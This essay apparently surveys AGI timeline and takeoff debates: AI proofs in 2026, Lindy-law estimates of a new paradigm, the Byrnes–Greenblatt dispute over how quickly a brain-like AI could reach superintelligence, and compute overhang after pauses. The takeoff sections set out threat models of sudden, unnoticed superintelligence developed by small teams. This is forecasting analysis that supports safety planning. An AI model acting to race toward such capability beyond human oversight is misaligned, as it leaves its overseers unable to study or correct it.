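In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers (2026) called the results extraordinarily impressive. He noted that LLMs could prove difficult statements, but that nearly all their solutions to the most famous problems were counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false. Gowers also thought that if LLMs were better than people at every part of mathematics, they would have produced many more results, given their speed.

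A larger batch came two months later, when OpenAI released 372 papers. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the papers' ideas once they understood them.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to any point stays very close to what a simple random model predicts. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several different proof-checkers.

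LLMs clearly can do more than repeat what people have written, because nobody had written this proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas that had worked on a simpler problem, and guided Claude to the right setting for them. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with dozens of striking steps, including choosing the length of a chain of operations at the centre of the argument.

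Alpöge's timeline of the advances that led to the proof begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, less than six weeks later. So one AI discovery seems to have contributed to another, although people published the first and decided what to do with it. This is some evidence against the view that LLMs can't build on new ideas. An LLM may not need to store a new idea in its weights if it can look it up.

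Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who thinks AGI will combine deep learning with other methods, considers the proof amazing but not a sign of AGI. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argues that today's AI could not have found it without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that at least hundreds of people built over several years and that has no equivalent in medicine or business. Marcus compares the proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a great achievement that led to little outside chess. He was less sure in October, when he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that OpenAI's system could be a real step towards AGI or could have no use beyond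 fields with checkable answers.

Marcus also notes that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof, but it is too soon to tell whether it contains any. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages, most of which Alpöge suspects are unnecessary. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas and explain them in their own terms.

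The proof doesn't contradict LeCun, who already thought mathematics suited LLMs. For the same reason, no proof could be strong evidence against his view, and robots and self-driving cars would test it better.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including improving AI. If so, LLMs' weakness in fields without clear answers may matter less, because they would only have to be good enough at AI research to find whatever they lack.

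The proofs are much weaker evidence about whether AI can carry out long projects without human help. Byrnes's example of what AGI should be able to do is write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human involvement. A founder may wait months to learn whether a decision was right, and even then may not know why, whereas Lean reports a faulty step in a proof at once. Alpöge also chose the overall direction, much as people still direct AI research at Anthropic.

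The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also shows how badly people can misjudge when a hard problem will be solved. A week beforehand, the forecasting site Metaculus still predicted a solution in 2035, and in July its forecast had been in the 2040s, though Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date. In June 2025, Byrnes had used the hypothesis as an example of a problem that might stay unsolved despite fame, a million-dollar prize and even billions in funding. He was right that a solution can take a long time. This one took 167 years, but the final advances took only a few weeks. A missing idea in AI could also be found quickly after a long wait, although nobody can yet state what that idea has to do, whereas mathematicians knew exactly what they were trying to prove.

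### Estimating the wait from past advances

Alexander offers a way to estimate the wait without knowing what the idea is. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Suppose a paradigm has lasted *s* years, and today is equally likely to fall at any point in its whole life. It will last at least *t* more years only if the part already over is no more than *s* ÷ (*s* + *t*) of the total. Since every fraction is equally likely:

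**chance that it lasts at least t more years = s ÷ (s + t)**

The chance that a paradigm survives falls to one half when *t* equals *s*, so a nine-year-old paradigm has an even chance of lasting nine more years. The chance that it has been replaced reaches 25% when *s* ÷ (*s* + *t*) is 0.75, which gives *t* = *s* ÷ 3.

To choose *s*, Alexander asks how much of today's AI a new paradigm would have to discard. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. LeCun and Marcus usually say that the field went wrong with LLMs and transformers, which date from 2017. Nine years had passed by 2026, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. An advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years.

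The table applies the same formula to other advances on Alexander's list:

| Latest advance of similar importance | Years since then | 25% chance of another within | Even chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years 4 months | 16 years | 24% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
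| Training from human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |

A breakthrough could take from 8 months to 20 years, depending on how big an idea AGI needs, and people disagree about that. Human feedback and reasoning, the last two rows of the table, added to the LLM paradigm without replacing it, so they are relevant only if AGI needs one more addition of that kind.

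Another weakness is that a new paradigm might not be the one that suffices. None of the advances on Alexander's list has been enough for AGI so far. If an advance as important as the transformer had a one-in-three chance of being enough, the chance of getting a sufficient one within three years would fall from 25% to about 8%. (This ignores the small chance of two such advances in that time.)

The formula also uses only the paradigm's age and treats today as an ordinary moment in its life. Alexander thinks this probably makes the estimates too long. New ideas may get harder to find, but the number of AI researchers has grown extremely fast, and AI is starting to contribute to their research.

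He also expects the timing to depend on how well LLMs are doing, because the leading companies have little reason to risk money on a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he predicts a few months of confusion while the companies tried ideas researchers had already proposed, followed by progress at about the old rate. A delay that short requires a good enough idea to exist already. Byrnes points out that neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the brain's cortex learns, and still disagree about the basics.

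### Five to twenty-five years

Byrnes guesses, from judgement rather than a formula, that the next paradigm will arrive 5 to 25 years from June 2025. He doesn't rule out 2030, because the field went from having no LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Companies spent part of those five years building data centres and training experts, and the next paradigm could use both from the start. But he doubts anyone will succeed in less than five years, judging by where researchers are now.

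But he also sees no reason to be confident that the idea will arrive before 2050. Useful ideas sometimes go unnoticed long after they become possible, as wheels on suitcases did.

Byrnes's range is close to Sutskever's 5 to 20 years and narrower than what Alexander's formula implies. Counting from 2026, the formula gives an advance like the transformer a 36% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 38% chance of taking between 5 and 25, and a 26% chance of taking longer. Neither estimate gives much support to people who are confident that they have decades to prepare. Byrnes adds that even a danger 25 years away would deserve urgent planning, since people already plan that far ahead for infrastructure and retirement.

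### If LLMs find the missing idea

The continuous path could also lead to the breakthrough. LLMs might be unable to become AGI themselves but good enough at research to discover a paradigm that can. Some people therefore see a new paradigm as just another step in AI speeding up AI research.

Byrnes replies that he doesn't expect LLMs to make the discovery. He thinks they will help, but only as other research tools have, such as Google's search engine or PyTorch, a widely used software library for building neural networks. Even if LLMs did find the new paradigm by themselves, he isn't sure he would care. Most safety researchers already work on the dangers of the period before the discovery, which he considers the lesser problem, and he wants to prepare for what comes after it.

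His first reply is harder to accept after the mathematics of 2026, in which AI suggested proof steps that its users would not have thought of, as a search engine does not. But finding a new paradigm would be harder to automate than proving a known statement. An AI researcher can score a new learning method by testing it on a small model, but the score may mislead, as it would have for the transformer. Inventing a method also takes research judgement, in which AI agents fell well short in the *IdeaTaste* comparison.

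His second reply is a good reason to study the new paradigm, but who finds the paradigm also affects how much time there is to study it. In the earlier worked example, the breakthrough path had 3.2 usable years. If LLMs halved its 11-year search and nothing else changed, the total would fall to 1 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 2.1 years. To get back to 3.2 years, the fraction of safety work that carries over would have to double from 0.2 to 0.4.

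## How fast would danger follow a breakthrough?

Steven Byrnes expects people to have at most two years, and possibly no time at all, to study a new paradigm between its first impressive results and the point where it becomes dangerous. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the most detailed reply to him, expects a takeoff of about six months to a few years. Although those ranges overlap, Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI will look useless until shortly before it is superintelligent, while Greenblatt expects weaker versions to be doing valuable work by then.

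### Why Byrnes expects so little warning

*Foom & Doom 1* starts by arguing that the human brain shows a better learning method exists than the ones AI uses today. Byrnes thinks most of human intelligence comes from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, and he believes they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. Eight billion people share this design, and it doesn't have to be re-engineered for someone to learn industrial design or steer a remote-controlled robot. He calls the algorithm a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and thinks LLMs lack it.

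His next premise is that a brain-like AI would build its own understanding from scratch, rather than begin by imitating people as LLMs do. It could still learn from people, as a student does. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. He says that reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took very little more. He expects the same of a general learner, because human ability would not limit what it could work out.

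Few people will pay attention to a new paradigm until it does something LLMs can't, and by then it must already be able to use language and do serious intellectual work. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would let an AI get that far but keep it from reaching superintelligence. He concludes that most of the research will happen while the paradigm still looks irrelevant. He compares its likely status to that of probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that has a few commercial uses and some enthusiasts but is ignored by almost everyone else.

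### Thirty person-years and one graphics card

Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do even the upper estimate in two years. He reads the *AI 2027* scenario as requiring millions of person-years for the same progress. A staff of 1,000 would take a thousand years to do one million person-years of work, so that scenario depends on AI doing most of the research.

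Byrnes's scenario doesn't need AI to do any of the research, although self-improving AI would shorten an already short takeoff. In terms of Bostrom's relation, takeoff is fast in *AI 2027* because effort grows even faster than difficulty, while Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low once researchers have the right method.

He converts this into zero to two years of calendar time. At the low end, a single training run could take an AI from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within about a week. He expects training from a random starting point to adult human ability to take a couple of weeks, because developers would already have learned to speed up training while working with toy models.

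Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run an AI with human-level ability at human speed, using about a thousandth of the compute that went into the largest LLMs of 2022. He bases this guess on his views about what the brain computes and doesn't defend it in the essay. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². One commenter on the essay priced 3 × 10²³ calculations at about $200,000 in 2025, which would put Byrnes's training run at roughly $13,000. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips.

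If training is this cheap, the developers have little reason to sell an early version. They don't need customers to pay for a data centre, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the AI than by preparing it for release. They might also hold it back for safety or ethical reasons, or because they were still testing it. Byrnes therefore thinks superintelligence will probably arrive before anyone has deployed the new AI, even inside the company that built it. He allows that an early version might have profitable uses in robotics. A group with a long lead and well-kept secrets could go slowly, but he thinks this would gain months rather than years.

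### Is the method simple, and would that make it quick?

Some readers doubt that the brain uses a much better learning method. One commenter cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's methods. The commenter adds that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well without clearly beating it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. But developers train those alternatives to predict text, just as they train transformers, so their similar performance is weak evidence about a method that learns differently.

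Greenblatt mainly objects to the inference that AI with a simple core can be developed quickly. Modern LLMs also have a simple core, which could be explained in a 30-page guide, yet today's models took many years of research. Greenblatt also thinks the brain is much more complicated than an LLM.

Another commenter argues that evolution can only keep changes that help straight away, so the brain's algorithm must consist of several parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there were 20 parts (the commenter made up the number), researchers might find a few, build an AGI that was very expensive or only as able as an unskilled worker, and then need years to find the rest. Byrnes replies that an AI missing some essential parts would still be worse than an LLM, so it wouldn't impress anyone.

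A third commenter uses the steam engine to show how this could happen. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder machines that worked, but somebody who copied a modern engine piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. Evolution shows that useful intermediate versions of the brain are possible, but researchers who copy the brain might not build them.

### What AlphaZero shows

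Greenblatt reads the history of board games differently. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and they played quite well with the help of human games and rules of thumb. AlphaZero's rise looks sudden partly because DeepMind gave it a lot of compute at once.

Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in compute improved AlphaZero's play by two to four standard deviations, a measure of how much human players differ in skill. Going from a skilled human level, about two standard deviations above the typical player, to a strongly superhuman level, 7.5 above, would then take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, Greenblatt expects a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations when AI matches the best humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

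How long it takes to increase an AI's compute 300-fold depends on how much it needed at first. If it ran on one graphics card, a company could give it 300 cards the same day. If it filled the largest data centre in the world, the increase would take about two and a half years, assuming effective compute kept growing tenfold a year as it has recently. The AlphaZero example therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement between Byrnes and Greenblatt, because they would still differ over whether the first version will need little compute.

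The analogy has another weakness. A Go program gets an exact result after every game and can play millions of games at almost no cost. An AI learning to run a business or a laboratory would often have to wait for results, and its failures could be expensive. Byrnes answers that bright people can teach themselves a great deal from a library or the internet. He thinks some existing training environments and free access to the web, especially YouTube, would probably be enough.

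### Would a weaker version come first?

Greenblatt expects developers to get a new method working with a lot of compute and make it efficient later. The first version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain to match top experts, while already beating them at some specific tasks. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a much larger cluster would have trained an AI that could do big parts of AI research. Byrnes thinks the efficiency work will come first, since nobody would spend a year on a training run that a few months of engineering could make much shorter.

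Developers might also combine the new method with LLMs, or train it on huge amounts of human text. Greenblatt thinks this would be possible with almost any paradigm, and that companies would do it to get useful results sooner. Progress would then be smoother, because the new method would first appear as an improvement to products people already used.

Byrnes doubts that imitation would help, because someone who automatically repeated whatever she heard in a given situation would probably stop asking what it meant and so understand less. Greenblatt answers that LLMs do more than repeat, since training on random computer code makes them better at many other things. The history of Go partly supports both sides. DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned from human games and was already very strong, but its successors became stronger without using human games.

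| | Byrnes | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the first powerful version | About one gaming card, or ten data-centre chips in practice | A very large cluster |
| Use before superintelligence | Probably none, except perhaps in robotics | Large parts of AI research |
| Link with LLMs | A separate method that imitation would hinder | Probably possible to combine with LLMs |
| Length of takeoff | 0 to 2 years | About 6 months to a few years, possibly a decade |

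In the same comments, Greenblatt put the chance of an extreme version of Byrnes's scenario at about 3%. In that version, a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group builds powerful AI. Byrnes's own claim is much broader, with a range that extends to two years. Greenblatt also thought LLMs would probably learn to automate AI research first, so someone who already assumes that AGI needs a breakthrough should use a higher estimate. Greenblatt gave a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and thought safety researchers somewhat underrated such jumps.

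Another commenter, with an intermediate view, expects a new paradigm's memory and continual learning to be poor at first and improve gradually, but still thinks takeoff would probably be faster than with LLMs "by some margin". Even with gradual improvement, an AI's usefulness could rise abruptly. Having to check its work limits how much labour it saves, and that limit nearly disappears once the AI is reliable enough to work unchecked.

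### What would hold a working method back?

Byrnes argues that for takeoff to be slow, some bottleneck must let AI do impressive work but keep it from superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't see what that would be, and asks his critics to name it. He thinks it reasonable to say that developers will have used up some of the easy improvements before AI reaches human level, such as more artificial neurons, higher speed or many cooperating copies, but says this can't be true of every ingredient. If researchers understood the brain in outline but got stuck on a detail, they could look for it in some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

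The five years between the transformer in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022 are a partial test of this question, because the basic method was already public. Compute was one bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so its full value appeared only as companies built larger data centres. The 2022 correction to how developers divided their compute may also have depended on scale. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

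Data was another bottleneck. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge argues that a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Millidge is fairly sure of this from experience but offers no detailed measurements. ChatGPT also depended on training on human feedback.

If Byrnes is right that his paradigm would need little compute and no huge collection of human text, two of the main causes of delay would mostly disappear, and the history of LLMs is consistent with a much shorter wait. If he is wrong about compute, Greenblatt's answer to his question is that the bottleneck is making an algorithm a thousand times more efficient. That would take a little over six years at the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate for recent algorithms.

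LLMs have also been clearly relevant to AGI since ChatGPT at the latest, and four years of enormous effort have not made them superintelligent. So a paradigm can spend years between becoming clearly relevant and reaching superintelligence. Byrnes can explain this by saying that imitation made LLMs useful early and then limited them. But if that makes LLMs an exception, he can't use them to support his figure of 30 person-years either, which leaves game-playing programs as his only AI examples.

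Even a much larger estimate might not mean much more time. If the gap took 3,000 person-years, a hundred times Byrnes's upper estimate, a team of 300 would need ten years. If LLM agents let each researcher do five times as much, the team would need two years. The agents' poor judgement about which research is worth doing might prevent so large a gain, but the better LLMs become at research, the less we can infer about the wait from the number of person-years.

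### What Byrnes revised in 2026

Greenblatt's comments led Byrnes to look into how LLMs had improved. He wanted to know whether researchers quickly get close to the best a method can do with the available data and hardware, or whether they need thousands of person-years to find improvements that add up to an enormous gain. A sudden takeoff is more plausible in the first case.

He associates that view with Paul Christiano, who is better known for arguing that takeoff will be slow. In 2018, Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given 2017's hardware, data and software tools but none of its AI, could get close to the state of the art in three years. That is 60 person-years, only twice Byrnes's upper figure.

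Byrnes first guessed that better learning algorithms had made LLM training three to five times as efficient, not counting gains from the transformer and the 2022 correction. He raised this to about ten times after readers objected. One reader had listed many innovations that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including a method of adjusting a network's weights that the reader thought had doubled efficiency alone. A member of Gundlach's team replied that their study covered only the period up to mid-2023. Byrnes also put techniques that let LLMs handle long texts in a separate category, because he considers them very important but can't measure them.

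The higher figure weakens his case slightly, since it leaves more for researchers to find after the main idea, but he kept his conclusion. In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* saying that any long series of improvements came from LLMs' reliance on data and compute, which brain-like AI wouldn't share. Training that takes little compute would also let researchers test ideas much faster. He calls the comparison with LLMs weak evidence in either direction. It is weaker still because efficiency is only part of what changed. Reasoning models came seven years after the transformer and gave LLMs new abilities, and a new paradigm might need similar additions.

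### What people could look for

Byrnes's scenario is hard to test early because he predicts that almost nothing will seem to be happening. A few more years without an impressive rival to LLMs would fit his view as well as anyone's. Evidence against him could come sooner, because he would be wrong about the short gap if a new kind of AI spent several years doing useful office or research work while remaining well below the best humans. Profitable robots wouldn't count against him, since he already allows for them.

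The hardware used to get the first striking results would be another clue. If they required one of the world's largest data centres, that would support Greenblatt's view. If a small team got them with ten chips, there would be much less reason to expect a long period of making the method more efficient. It would also help to know whether companies could add parts of the new method to an LLM and get steady gains. Byrnes doubts they could, because he thinks LLM developers already know about every useful part of the brain's design except the cortex's algorithm.

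Researchers could also train small versions with different amounts of compute and measure how much they improve as compute increases. Greenblatt can imagine a method that gains four to six standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, instead of the expected 1.2, and would then expect AI to pass through the human range in months or perhaps weeks. The tests would have to measure learning as well as knowledge, because an AI that keeps learning might fail a task on the day of the test and work it out later. Testers would need to give it an unfamiliar subject and see how fast it improved.

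All of these checks require someone to examine the new method while most people still ignore it, and a small private team might not publish its results. The amount of notice matters a lot in the earlier worked example, where the breakthrough path takes 12 years and a fifth of earlier safety work carries over. That path has 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 years of usable lead time with no notice, 4.0 years with Byrnes's maximum of two years' notice, and 4.8 years with three years' notice, which is within Greenblatt's range.

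## What happens when hardware runs ahead of ideas?

Companies have filled their data centres with chips for LLMs, but those chips could also run other kinds of AI. If somebody finds a better method, its developers may be able to give it thousands of times more hardware almost at once. A pause in AI development could lead to a similar jump if chips kept improving while a law stopped companies from training larger models.

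### What people mean by overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. *Taboo “compute overhang”* finds that researchers don't agree on a meaning and suggests defining an overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. A company needs hardware both to train an AI and to run copies of it, so both definitions are useful.

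The cause of an overhang also affects how much time people have to prepare. A missing idea causes an overhang mainly on the breakthrough path. Chips improve for years because of their other uses, and the eventual breakthrough benefits from all of that progress. A pause matters more as a cause on the continuous path, where developers already know how to improve AI with more compute and would do so as soon as the pause ended.

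### Why a late breakthrough could be abrupt

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a popular argument that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. According to this argument, computers powerful enough to match the brain would become affordable within several decades, and the software would follow within about two more decades. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) explains why the software might take longer. Hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of computer scientists had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically. Some research has to happen in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

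If hardware is the bottleneck, Sandberg expects the first human-level AI to need about the largest computer its developers can afford. They would have little hardware left for extra copies, so further progress would depend on how fast they could get more hardware. If ideas are the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving after it is good enough to run a human-level AI. Once the missing idea is found, developers can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg concludes that an early arrival would probably be gradual and a late one abrupt, and finds it hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and gradual.

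Advanced AI could still arrive late and smoothly if the new method starts out very inefficient, as Greenblatt expects, because its first version could then need all the computing power of even a huge data centre. The stock of AI chips could also shrink before the breakthrough if LLMs disappointed investors and companies stopped buying chips, since the chips last only several years.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT was spent scaling up, and "we've already scaled up". He expects that any leading company willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. This assumes the new method suits existing chips, which are designed mainly to multiply large grids of numbers and might run other kinds of calculation poorly.

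Sandberg saw few good ways to prepare. He suggested building institutions that could handle an unexpected breakthrough, but doubted that people would maintain expensive protections against something that seemed unlikely. He also considered pushing for an earlier arrival through brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a copy of it as software. But neuroscientists might get stuck too, and hardware would keep improving in the meantime.

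### How many copies could today's hardware run?

Epoch AI measures the world's AI hardware in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In its *AI Chip Sales*, a chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two. A chip's real performance can differ from its specifications.

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which roughly 16 million were probably running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million of them (plausible range 1.3 to 2.2 million). The largest site is now SpaceX's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI projected would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026.

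To turn these figures into copies of a brain-sized AI, one has to make several assumptions:

- An H100 can do at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, the conversion in *Compute & Hardware*, and AI software achieves 30% of that.
- A copy running at human speed needs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Nobody knows the right figure, so the table also shows results for a hundredth of that amount and a hundred times as much.
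- The owners use all of the hardware for this one purpose.
- All the copies share one set of weights, so memory does not limit their number.

**copies = H100-equivalents × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ÷ operations per second for one copy**

| Hardware | At 10¹³ operations per second | At 10¹⁵ | At 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (1.1 million) | 33 million | 330,000 | 3,300 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 (1.7 million) | 51 million | 510,000 | 5,100 |
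| All running AI chips, end of 2025 (16 million) | 480 million | 4.8 million | 48,000 |

In the middle case, one site could run 330,000 copies. Working all 168 hours of the week, they could put in as many hours as about 1.4 million people with 40-hour jobs. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming card can run one copy, Colossus 2 could run more than a million.

The assumption about memory could change these numbers just as much. Suppose a brain-sized model has 100 trillion connections and stores each one in a single byte. Its weights would take up 100 terabytes, enough to fill 1,250 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. Copies of an LLM can share their weights because the weights are frozen. If every copy kept learning, each would need its own weights, and 1.1 million H100s would have room for only 880 copies. Developers might avoid this by storing what each copy learned as small changes to a shared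 set.

Training could also be quick. Thirty years of a brain's activity at 10¹⁵ operations per second is about 10²⁴ operations, which Colossus 2 could do in about 50 minutes. If the AI needed a thousand times as much calculation as a person to learn the same things, training would take about a month. Both times are minimums, because a person learns things in order, and developers might not be able to split that learning among a million chips.

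Most of this hardware is already in use. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% this year because supply was tight. A company that wanted to use chips for a new method would have to take them from other work. This would be easiest for the leading developers. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, so it could have moved more than 800,000 H100-equivalents to a new method without cutting off any customers. A small company with a breakthrough would have to rent chips or find a richer partner, which would take time and might alert others to the discovery.

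### Copies of an LLM

LLMs need far more compute to train than to run. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, estimates that the hardware used to train an LLM-like AGI could run millions of copies of it at once. So there could be plenty of hardware to run copies even if AGI comes early, by scaling LLMs, whereas Sandberg's argument suggests there would be little to spare.

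A rough calculation shows why. Training a model on a token (a short piece of text) takes about three times as much computation as producing one. Suppose developers train a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same chips could then produce about 10 million tokens per second, enough for a million copies writing 10 tokens per second each. The model's size doesn't change this result, because a larger model needs proportionately more computation both to train and to run. In practice there would be fewer copies, because chips are less efficient at writing text than at processing it in training.

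An early AGI could therefore also arrive with an overhang. Sandberg's reassuring argument holds only if AGI needs nearly all of its developer's hardware both to train and to run.

### What happened after pauses in other technologies

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for past cases in which an outside obstacle held back a technology while an important input, such as engines for cars, kept improving. If pauses create overhangs, progress in these cases should have been unusually fast once the obstacle was gone. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports that he found no good example in several hundred graphs.

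The closest example was the land speed record, which rose steadily until 1939 and then stopped when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a car with a jet engine broke the record for the first time. The record then rose very fast for two years, almost back to its old trend, before stalling again. Heninger points out that land speed records had little economic or military value. If they had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

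He also considered Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. He could not find comparable data on production costs, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Supporters of nuclear power say that looser regulation could bring construction costs back down to 1960s levels, about a tenth of today's, but they don't expect costs to fall to the level they would have reached by now if the 1960s trend had continued.

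Heninger offers several reasons why overhangs from pauses are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as happened with recombinant DNA. Investors and students may move to other fields during a ban, and students are especially slow to return. Progress in the input may also slow if a large customer stops buying it. This is not a concern for jet engines, since makers of very fast cars buy almost none of them, but AI companies are among the most important buyers of advanced chips.

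The search is moderately good evidence against assuming that AI would catch up after a pause. It can't show how often technologies catch up, because Heninger did not count how many of the pauses had an outside cause.

Heninger set aside two cases because technical difficulty, not an outside event, caused the delay, but these cases are more relevant to a required breakthrough. The amount of data that optical fibres could carry, multiplied by the distance they could carry it, grew steadily through three generations of the technology. The fourth generation needed three design changes to work together. Progress stalled until engineers had all three, then sped up enough to return to the old trend. Particle accelerators went through similar cycles, in which gains from an existing design shrank until a new design restarted rapid growth. Both cases support the idea that progress can be very fast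 once somebody solves a design problem, although the fibres did not overtake their earlier trend.

### Would a pause waste time?

People who worry about overhang argue that a pause could leave less time for the most useful safety research. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2023 essay, illustrates their view with a ten-point scale. AI could gain one point a year for ten years, or stay at zero for nine years and gain all ten in the last. Researchers would have years to study moderately advanced models in the first case and only months in the second.

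The essay replies that a pause obviously helps if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during it. It also argues that AI would probably not catch up fully, because companies would spend less on chips, research and data centres, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the missing work would still have to be done one step after another once the pause ended.

Its main point is that an overhang reduces researchers' time with advanced models only if AI catches up in less time than a slow final stretch would have taken. Many people who expect a slow final stretch think it would last only a couple of years. For a pause to remove much of that time, AI would have to catch up within months, or a year at most.

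Whether a pause gives people more useful time to prepare depends on how fast AI advances afterward and how much a paused year is worth. Suppose the last stretch before dangerous AI would take three years, and a three-year pause begins at the start of it. If AI then covers that stretch in one year, people have three years with existing models and one with steadily stronger ones. Those four years are worth more than the original three if a paused year is worth more than two-thirds of a normal one. If the stretch takes two years after the pause, a paused year only has to be worth more than a third of a normal one. If it still takes three years, the pause loses no preparation time.

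A one-year pause is probably more useful to governments than to alignment researchers. Officials can use it to pass laws, hire inspectors and negotiate, none of which requires a stronger model. A researcher studying a problem that appears only in stronger models might learn very little during the pause. Pacing would create a smaller overhang than a complete stop, because developers would keep training stronger models, but more slowly.

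### Checking a 32,000-fold estimate

In the comments on the essay, one reader estimated that the largest training runs could be about 32,000 times larger after a three-year pause. The reader assumed that chips would improve fourfold a year, giving a factor of 64, and that algorithms would improve at least as much. Doubling the spending per run every year would contribute another factor of 8, for a total of 64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768.

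Genewein and colleagues estimate that AI chips become 50% more cost-effective each year and that spending grows by 150%, with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. Epoch AI's measured trends for chips and spending are slower, with chips becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year and the largest cloud companies increasing their capital spending by about 70%.

| Growth over three years | The reader's estimate | Epoch AI's hardware trends | Genewein and colleagues' trends |
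|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 64 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Algorithms | 64 | 27 | 27 |
| Spending | 8 | 4.9 | 15.6 |
| Total | About 32,800 | About 290 | About 1,400 |

The middle column uses Genewein and colleagues' figure for algorithms, because Epoch AI's hardware trends don't include one. The reader's total is between 23 and 112 times too high by these measures, mainly because of the figure for chips. The figure for algorithms is the most uncertain. MIRI's much higher estimate would push the total above the reader's, but that estimate partly reflects how fast followers catch up.

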